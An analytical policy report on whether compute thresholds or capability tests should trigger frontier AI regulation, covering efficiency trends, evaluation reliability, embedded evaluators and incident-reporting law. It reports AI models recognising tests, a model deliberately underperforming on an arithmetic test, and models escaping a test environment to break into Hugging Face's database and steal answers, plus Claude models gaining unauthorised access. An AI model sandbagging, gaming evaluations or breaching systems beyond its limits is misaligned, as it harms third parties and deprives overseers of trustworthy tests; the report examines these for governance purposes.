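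The omnibus added a ban to the AI Act that covers both use and design. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in a picture consented. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images. Providers break it if they sell a system for that purpose, or if its design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban is defined by a harmful use, but providers, who can change the product, share responsibility for preventing it.

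Other defenders would keep rules about use separate from rules about models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* would leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to laws such as Colorado's, and reserve frontier laws for models whose capabilities create exceptional risks. This is a more modest position than the veto message suggested, because it does not require rules about use to deal with catastrophic risk, including any danger from unreleased models.

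## Does training compute still track capability?

To enforce a separate law for exceptionally capable models, a regulator needs a way to find them. Supporters of compute thresholds would look among the largest training runs, but supporters of capability thresholds expect that search to miss more and more of these models.

Defenders of compute thresholds rely mainly on the claim that, on any given date, the most capable models tend to be those trained with the most compute. A figure written into a statute works only if a stronger claim is true, that 10^26 operations will produce roughly the same capability in five years as they do today. Heim and Koessler don't make the stronger claim, and they want regulators to update thresholds as the technology changes.

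If the ranking claim is right, a dangerous ability should appear first in one of the largest training runs and only later in smaller ones, which gives regulators time to react. Critics expect the delay to be short and some models below the threshold to be among the best in the world.

### How fast the compute for a fixed ability falls

Researchers often estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by finding successive models that reached that ability with less compute and fitting a line to the results. Several estimates made this way or by similar methods are close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three: a halving of the compute needed every eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain each year, and a threefold yearly gain among open models.

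Newer estimates are higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the evidence. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published the highest serious estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Its 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability, and the median of the same data is 16-fold.

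If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years it takes to fall tenfold is:

t = 1 ÷ log₁₀ r

If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold each year, it takes 1 ÷ log₁₀(3) = 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years, to fall tenfold. The table applies the same formula to an ability that needs 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall | Basis | Time until 10^25 is enough | Compute needed after two years |
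|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | Earlier estimates | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months | 4.0 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted estimate | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that needed 10^26 operations when New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 would need only 10^25 by spring 2028. If it falls tenfold a year, the ability would reach that level by spring 2027. Even on the slow estimates, compute requirements fall quickly compared with the time legislators usually take to revise a statute.

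The exact rate is unreliable. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so each trend line is based on a handful of models, and a single pair can imply an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall 244-million-fold each year. Developers also tune models to benchmarks, which exaggerates progress on the abilities that benchmarks measure. A cleaner comparison is between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released five years apart and trained with about the same compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Ho calculates from the difference a yearly efficiency gain of two to five times.

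Ho also finds the tenfold rate hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. It would mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Better training data is probably part of the explanation. Another part is that some improvements save more compute in larger runs. In one set of experiments, replacing an older design, the LSTM, with a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Those experiments never exceeded 10^18 operations, so they don't show that the pattern continues unchanged to 10^26. If it does hold in larger runs, a regulator can't correct every threshold at the same rate, because the compute needed for a given ability may fall more slowly near 10^23 operations than near 10^26.

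### Distillation, reinforcement learning and inference

In distillation, a small student model learns from a larger teacher, which can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's measured example is DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. At the same ratio, a teacher trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have a student trained with 4.5 × 10^24, below both the American and the European thresholds.

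Ho thinks such large savings are probably less relevant to the leading models. Distillation also doesn't let a student go beyond what larger models have already achieved, so a large run still has to come first, as defenders of compute thresholds expect. But the student may belong to a different company, and a compute threshold won't cover it. Harned explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a company with both models could also exploit this gap by keeping the teacher off the EU market and selling only the student, though the Commission could still prevent this by using its power to designate models below the threshold.

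Reinforcement learning weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability, because it improves a model after pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it alone as a limit.

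机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, gives the figures below. The score comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Lower loss is better, but the two companies' losses cannot be compared because each measures loss in its own way.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
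| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads OpenAI's data as showing little change in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 would have come from later stages of training. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

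More recently the pattern has reversed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. According to 机器之心, their organisation, METR, saw no comparable acceleration in the capability index. The same improvement in loss therefore came with a smaller gain in capability than before.

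These figures weaken the case for regulating by pretraining loss more than the case for regulating by training compute, because a law can count the operations used for reinforcement learning. A count of total compute would include some of the work that turned a GPT-4o-class model into o3. Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would encourage developers to move work from pretraining into reinforcement learning, and counting total compute would give them less reason to do so. But even total compute doesn't consistently rank models by capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis that found GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was only about six months older, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

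The training total doesn't include inference compute. In December 2024 the ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract visual puzzles, reported that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the contest's spending limit. With 172 times as much inference compute, the same model scored 87.5 per cent. The extra 12 points were expensive, but someone planning one serious attack may be willing to pay for a few very good answers. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows a similar effect in models that act as agents. Raising the usual limits on inference changes both the difficulty of the tasks an agent can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move.

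Users can also combine models. Harned describes a system that passed answers among six freely available models and beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, although each of the six had used less than 10^26 operations in training. That test measures which chatbot answers an automated judge prefers, so it provides little evidence about dangerous abilities. GPT-4o was probably below 10^26 too. The bigger problem is how to define a model, because the combined system has no training run of its own.

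### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

The most important recent evidence comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect. On 4 December 2026, McCandlish wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", used less than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), reports that McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning.

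In a 2025 note reproduced by Simon Willison, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. More than a year later, most new Claude models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

The disclosure contradicts the idea that a developer must exceed 10^26 operations to advance the frontier. It doesn't show that Anthropic's best models are below the threshold, because McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest line, might well have used more, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov's working guess for Fable 5 was 3 × 10^26. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated about 10^27 for Mythos by assuming that Anthropic ran 300 megawatts of chips for three months at 40 per cent of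 their peak speed. That figure reflects how much compute Anthropic could have used, and McCandlish said that estimates made this way are too high.

Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 on Anthropic's index in September, up from the 169.9 that the company's flagship, Fable 5, scored in June. The ranking claim depends on how much training compute Opus 5.5 used, which is among the missing totals. If it used less than 10^26 operations, it was below the American threshold despite being clearly better than the June flagship. If it used more, as Nesov suspects, the models below the threshold may be only Anthropic's second tier, and the ranking claim still holds.

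Kaplan goes further, according to 机器之心, and thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. The developer would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, the size of a company's computing budget will remain informative even when the size of its largest run no longer is. Anthropic isn't neutral, because it has been asking for a lower compute threshold since June, but its statement is specific enough for an auditor to check.

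### How many models exceed each threshold

A threshold can also fail by covering too many models. Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 operations, and names 22 more that might have been. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The projection combines trends in spending, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of models released each year. Depending on assumptions about investment, the figure ranges from about 10 to 80 for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. These totals leave out obscure models and count a base model and its post-trained versions as one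 model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more.

The start of 2027 is less than a month away, but we have no good public count to check the projection of 30. Epoch AI's list stops in about mid-2025. McCandlish's disclosure makes 30 look high, because one of the three leading American laboratories released most of its 2026 models without passing 10^26. The low scenario of about 10 may be closer. However, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

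Many of the estimates behind such counts have a further weakness. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, as it did for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. On models whose compute is known, this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also assumes that compute predicts performance, so its estimates can't be used as evidence for that relationship. A model that performs well because of better methods will look as if its developer used a great deal of compute. Epoch AI leaves reasoning models out of this procedure for a similar reason.

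The European threshold is likely to cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It also forecasts that a threshold covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a much steadier number, about 14 to 16 a year. A relative threshold depends only on the ranking claim being true, but the regulator must know the size of the largest run.

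A fixed threshold can become more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 49 per cent a year. At that rate, the chip cost of a training run of 10^26 operations would fall from $70 million in 2024 to about $32 million two years later. More developers could then cross the threshold, including some whose models are far behind the best. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls tenfold a year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take only 10^24 after two years, at a cost of about $300,000. If it falls threefold a year, the cost would be about $3.5 million. Many more companies can afford either sum than could afford $70 million.

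A threshold of 10^26 FLOP already fails to single out the most advanced models. It covers Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 and which is well above the threshold, although newer models have long since overtaken it. It misses some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026. The problem is somewhat different for a law aimed at a particular dangerous ability. As methods improve, each training run above the threshold becomes more likely to produce that ability, so over-inclusion may shrink, but the number of dangerous models below the threshold grows.

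### The critics of 2024 and the defenders' reply

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research laboratory, made the best-known early case against compute thresholds in a July 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. It argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly. Cohere developed the point in a paper for policymakers that month. In one of its examples, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to teach a system to recognise cats, and a year later researchers solved the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

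Cohere also observed that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Llama 3 8B also used only about a fifth of the training compute. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the usual formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama 3 8B came out only seven months after Falcon 180B.

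Cohere was less accurate about the thresholds. It wrote that no existing model was likely to meet them, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the European threshold. Cohere also builds smaller models than the largest laboratories do, which gives it a commercial reason to question whether size matters. Later developments have nevertheless supported its technical argument, because the compute needed for a given ability has kept falling and reinforcement learning has become far more important since 2024.

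Defenders can reply that Llama and Falcon came from different developers with different methods. Meta's own 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 used about 50 times as much compute as the 8-billion version and was much more capable. Among Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5.2 has a larger pretrained base than Opus 5.5 and scores two points higher. The analysis that found GPT-5 had used less compute than its predecessor also predicted that GPT-6 probably would not use less than GPT-5. A developer that finds a better method can usually apply it to large runs as well as small ones, and some methods help large runs most. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which the mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations but 4 at 10^25.

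This reply is persuasive for models that one developer builds at one time with the same methods, but weaker across developers. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) judged that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, then the largest known pretraining runs, did not seem qualitatively much better than models trained with much less compute. It allowed that OpenAI had probably not applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively. Pretraining itself may therefore not be at fault, but a regulator who used compute to find the best model of early 2025 would still have picked the wrong one.

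So large training runs are a reasonable place to start looking for new abilities, but no fixed number of operations has corresponded to the same level of capability for long. It is still unclear how often a regulator would have to change the number, because the companies keep the necessary data private.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful data would be the total training compute of every leading model since 2023, including unreleased ones, with separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Developers would have to count compute the same way, and evaluators would have to run the same tests on each model with the same inference budget. Anyone could then check how many of the ten most capable models on a given date were also among the ten trained with the most compute.

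The same records would show how long dangerous abilities stay confined to large training runs. For example, evaluators could note when a model first broke into a well-protected system without human help, and when a model trained with a tenth of the compute first did the same. A gap of two or three years would give a regulator time to test the first model and lower the threshold before the second appeared. If the gap were six months, the regulator would need another way to find the second model.

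Developers usually change their methods and the size of their training runs at the same time, so records of past models can't fully separate the effects of the two. A laboratory could separate them by training models of several sizes with its 2024 methods and again with its current ones, then comparing how much compute each set of methods needed to reach the same ability. Epoch AI suggests similar experiments with larger training runs than academics can afford, and Davidson has called on AI companies to publish data on how their efficiency gains depend on scale. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, and those evaluators could confirm the compute totals without revealing how the companies train their models.

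## Can capability tests carry legal duties?

If any fixed threshold for training compute soon becomes outdated, a law can measure capability directly, but it then depends on the quality of the tests. OpenAI's own leaders decided that Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold. If a regulator had made that decision, a company that disagreed could have gone to court over months of delayed training.

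A legal test therefore has to meet demands that a company's internal test doesn't. Like any trigger, it has to be hard to game, and it has to produce a result before harm occurs. Two competent teams should also get much the same result from the same model, and a court has to be able to examine how the testers reached it.

### Measuring the same model twice

METR's "time horizon" is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes about half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data behind it. METR had timed people on each task and treated the average time of their successful attempts as the task's exact length. Accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the people METR timed were consistently faster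 or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

Suppose a law applied to models with a horizon above 16 hours. With a measurement error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a model measured at 10 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours, so the measurement wouldn't settle whether the law applied. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which means they doubled every three and a half months. At that pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months.

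The growth rate is much steadier, changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the reanalysis. An error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor also does not affect comparisons between them. A rule that compared each model with the current leader would therefore be easier to defend than one that set a threshold in hours.

Test questions also leak. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, 64 of the tasks in HCAST, about 34 per cent, have public solutions, which have almost certainly entered the training data of leading models. METR draws on HCAST to measure the time horizon, but it is unclear how many of those 64 tasks it uses. A regulator could keep its questions secret, but a company that disputed its result would want to see them. Courts can let a company's lawyers and experts inspect confidential material under a protective order. The regulator might then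 need new questions, and good ones take a long time to write.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A test shows what a model did with particular tools, instructions and time, so someone else may get more out of the same model. In one of Anthropic's tests for automated research, the model rewrites a small program to run faster on a chip. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equal to about 40 hours of expert work. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. That was more than double the result with Anthropic's standard setup.

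A law with a pass mark of 300 would have covered or exempted Opus 4.6 depending on the scaffold. The legislature could set the mark at 150 to allow for a scaffold that doubles a model's score, but the law would then also cover models that no scaffold could bring to 300. The legislature would also be guessing how much future tools will help.

Outsiders can find such improvements soon after release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025. Within three weeks, a small company called Poetiq raised the score to 54 per cent by having the model check and revise its answers, without retraining it. The cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 per puzzle.

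The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that breaks into a system on 10 per cent of attempts has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Whether it exceeds a 50 per cent threshold depends on how many attempts the law allows. One attempt is a fair test if a failure would alert the defenders, but 20 may be more realistic if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

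The law should therefore treat high and low scores differently. If a model completes a dangerous task under proper test conditions, it is capable of that task, and the duty can begin at once. A low score shows only that these testers didn't get the model to succeed. It could justify a temporary exemption, which would end when better tools appeared or the developer retrained the model.

### When a model recognises a test

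A low score is even less reassuring if the model can detect that it is being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked several models to tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Later that year, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. In January 2026 Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 very often mentioned being tested. According to the model's system card, Apollo doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

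A model's recognition that it is being tested does the most damage to tests of how it chooses to behave, and affects tests of ability only if the model deliberately does worse than it could. In 2024, Apollo gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, and its accuracy fell from 99 per cent to 34 per cent when accompanying documents said that a high score would lead developers to remove its skill at arithmetic. The setting was artificial and the result doesn't show how often this happens in real evaluations, but a legal capability threshold also attaches an unwelcome consequence to a high score.

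In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the company's alignment assessment. METR was reassured partly by weeks of public use without a major incident, which is useful evidence but comes too late to inform a decision about release. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations the possibility that this awareness was more common than the company believed.

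### What regulators changed after Volkswagen

Car regulators have dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, although the model had passed its laboratory tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that ran the full emissions controls only when it detected a laboratory test. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

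A week after its accusation, the agency told carmakers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions, but it didn't say what those tests would be. The EU had begun preparing road tests before the scandal. It made them compulsory for new types of car from September 2017, initially allowing nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Since September 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on the market, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

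Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to detect tests, a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A rule like the American ban on "defeat devices" could still work for AI, because the ban depends mainly on whether a device weakens emissions controls in normal use, and regulators don't have to prove what the engineers intended. An AI law could require developers to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use and report any large difference, whatever the cause.

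However, road testing is a better check on cars than it would be on dangerous abilities in AI models. A few hours of driving reveal a car's pollution because it pollutes on every journey, whereas a model might be able to help with a weapon for years before anyone asked it to.

### How quickly tests run out

Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, shows how quickly a useful test can become too easy. Researchers at Stanford University introduced it in August 2024, and Anthropic used it to track the cyber abilities that its safety policy required it to monitor. The first result below comes from the Stanford team and the others from Anthropic.

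| Date | Model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 17.5% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 35.9% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 76.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | about 100% |

The extra attempts account for part of the rise, but the score more than doubled in the seven months between the two middle results, which were based on the same number of attempts. If the EU had written Cybench into the AI Act when the Act entered into force, the test would have become too easy to measure the leading models six months before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

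A saturated test can still trigger a legal duty, because a model with a perfect score is above any pass mark. But it no longer helps show that a model is below a more serious threshold. A model with a perfect score on competition puzzles may or may not be able to attack a power grid. To find out, someone has to run a harder and more expensive study, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Anthropic has the same problem with its threshold for automated research. Its best task-based tests for this ability have saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on a security blog. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November that these abilities were becoming harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

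Without a harder test, a developer has to rely on less rigorous evidence. In its February risk report, Anthropic used a survey of people who worked with its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A court would have good reason to reject a survey like this as the basis for a legal duty.

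### What METR found at Anthropic in autumn 2026

In its August report, which covered models up to mid-July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to cyberattacks its models had recently carried out during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

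METR's assessment of that estimate, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

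Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers found the model's limited capability the most convincing part of the safety case, which gives lawmakers some reason to require that capability be measured. But this reassurance will weaken as models improve, and the evidence about alignment isn't yet strong enough to replace it.

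Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that its models had not crossed its threshold for automated research. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold.

The outcome of a legal dispute over such a case could depend on who has the burden of proof. A finding of "plausible" would not be enough if a regulator had to show that the model had probably crossed the threshold, but it could bring the duties into force if the developer had to show that the model was below it. The AI Act already puts the burden on the developer once a model passes the Act's compute threshold, and a capability rule could do the same after a high score on a screening test.

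The evidence would be harder to debate in public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a related assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it might help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. When American judges decide whether to admit scientific testimony, they consider factors such as whether the method has a known error rate and whether other experts have reviewed it. They are usually more lenient when they review an agency's decision, but the agency still has to justify it from the record. A judge can read secret evidence in private, but then independent scientists can't point out mistakes in it.

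These reviews were also slow for a legal trigger. The second appeared 113 days after the date of the models it covered, more than four times as long as OpenAI took to release Astra after its first warning.

### Drugs, aircraft and embedded evaluators

Supporters of capability rules can answer that governments already rely on imperfect tests. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a given side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators kept requiring drug trials and relied on later monitoring to catch what the trials missed.

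Makers of large airliners have to show that everyone can leave the aircraft within 90 seconds using half the exits. In 2006 Airbus got 873 people out of an A380 in 78 seconds. The volunteers were healthy and there was no smoke, so the result poorly predicts how a real evacuation would go. But every manufacturer has to meet the same clear target, and a cabin that fails the test is plainly unsafe.

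This is a good reply to anyone who demands a perfect test before legislating, but it is less persuasive when a low score permits the release of a powerful model. Unlike an airliner, a model can gain new abilities when a stranger writes better software for it, and unlike a drug, it can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

Outside evaluators are also gaining better access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that tests of the finished model come too late, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face began much earlier in development. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic also gave them company hardware and office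 space, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

OpenAI announced a more limited programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Apollo also secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, so if it reports no problems, readers will be able to tell whether that is because the investigation was narrow.

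In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that OpenAI's programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four groups seem free to speak to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but agreed that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

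Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects more broadly that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Legislation could fix the last problem by giving evaluators a right of access, as bank examiners have. Funding and conflict-of-interest rules would help with the other two, but few people outside the companies and their social circle have the necessary expertise.

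### Evidence that would settle the matter

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control and the companies' claims are too vague to verify. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the models. Publishing it would also begin to give courts the error rates and expert criticism they look for.

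A regulator could measure repeatability by having several independent teams test the same model at the same time, with equal budgets and without seeing one another's results. It could then retest the model every six months with the best tools available. The size of the increases in the model's score would show how large a safety margin a pass mark needs and how long a low score should remain valid.

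Evaluators inside the companies could also compare how a model behaves in tests with records of its real use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that should provide some of this evidence by checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat. If independent teams usually agreed, and models seldom crossed the threshold when retested within a year, legislators could reasonably let a low score exempt a model for a year. If models often crossed it within months, legislators could still impose duties based on a high score, but should not lift them based on a low score alone.

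## Does harm wait for deployment?

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities on their own computers before they release it. Rules tied to release or use don't cover these tests, because they apply only once a customer can reach the model or an employer starts to rely on it. In July 2026, one such test harmed another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with the filters that normally block such work switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and, according to OpenAI (2026), a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release. Without being told to, the models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production database to steal the answers to the test. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*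 (2026), a hearing briefing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

Anthropic then reviewed its own cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. Ortutay's news article *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) also covers incidents at Google and Meta.

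These cases show that harm can start before release, but not how often it does. Companies chose to disclose them, and nobody outside those companies knows how many similar tests ended without trouble. Because developers remove safeguards for such tests, the version inside the company can be more dangerous than the one it sells.

### Why the state laws arguably required no report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that this definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack.

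Three of its four categories require actual harm. One covers the theft of a model's files and another covers the loss of control over a model, but both apply only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause damage above $1 billion. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

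The fourth category requires no injury. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the incident also meets two other conditions.

| Element | Reason to think the attack meets it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
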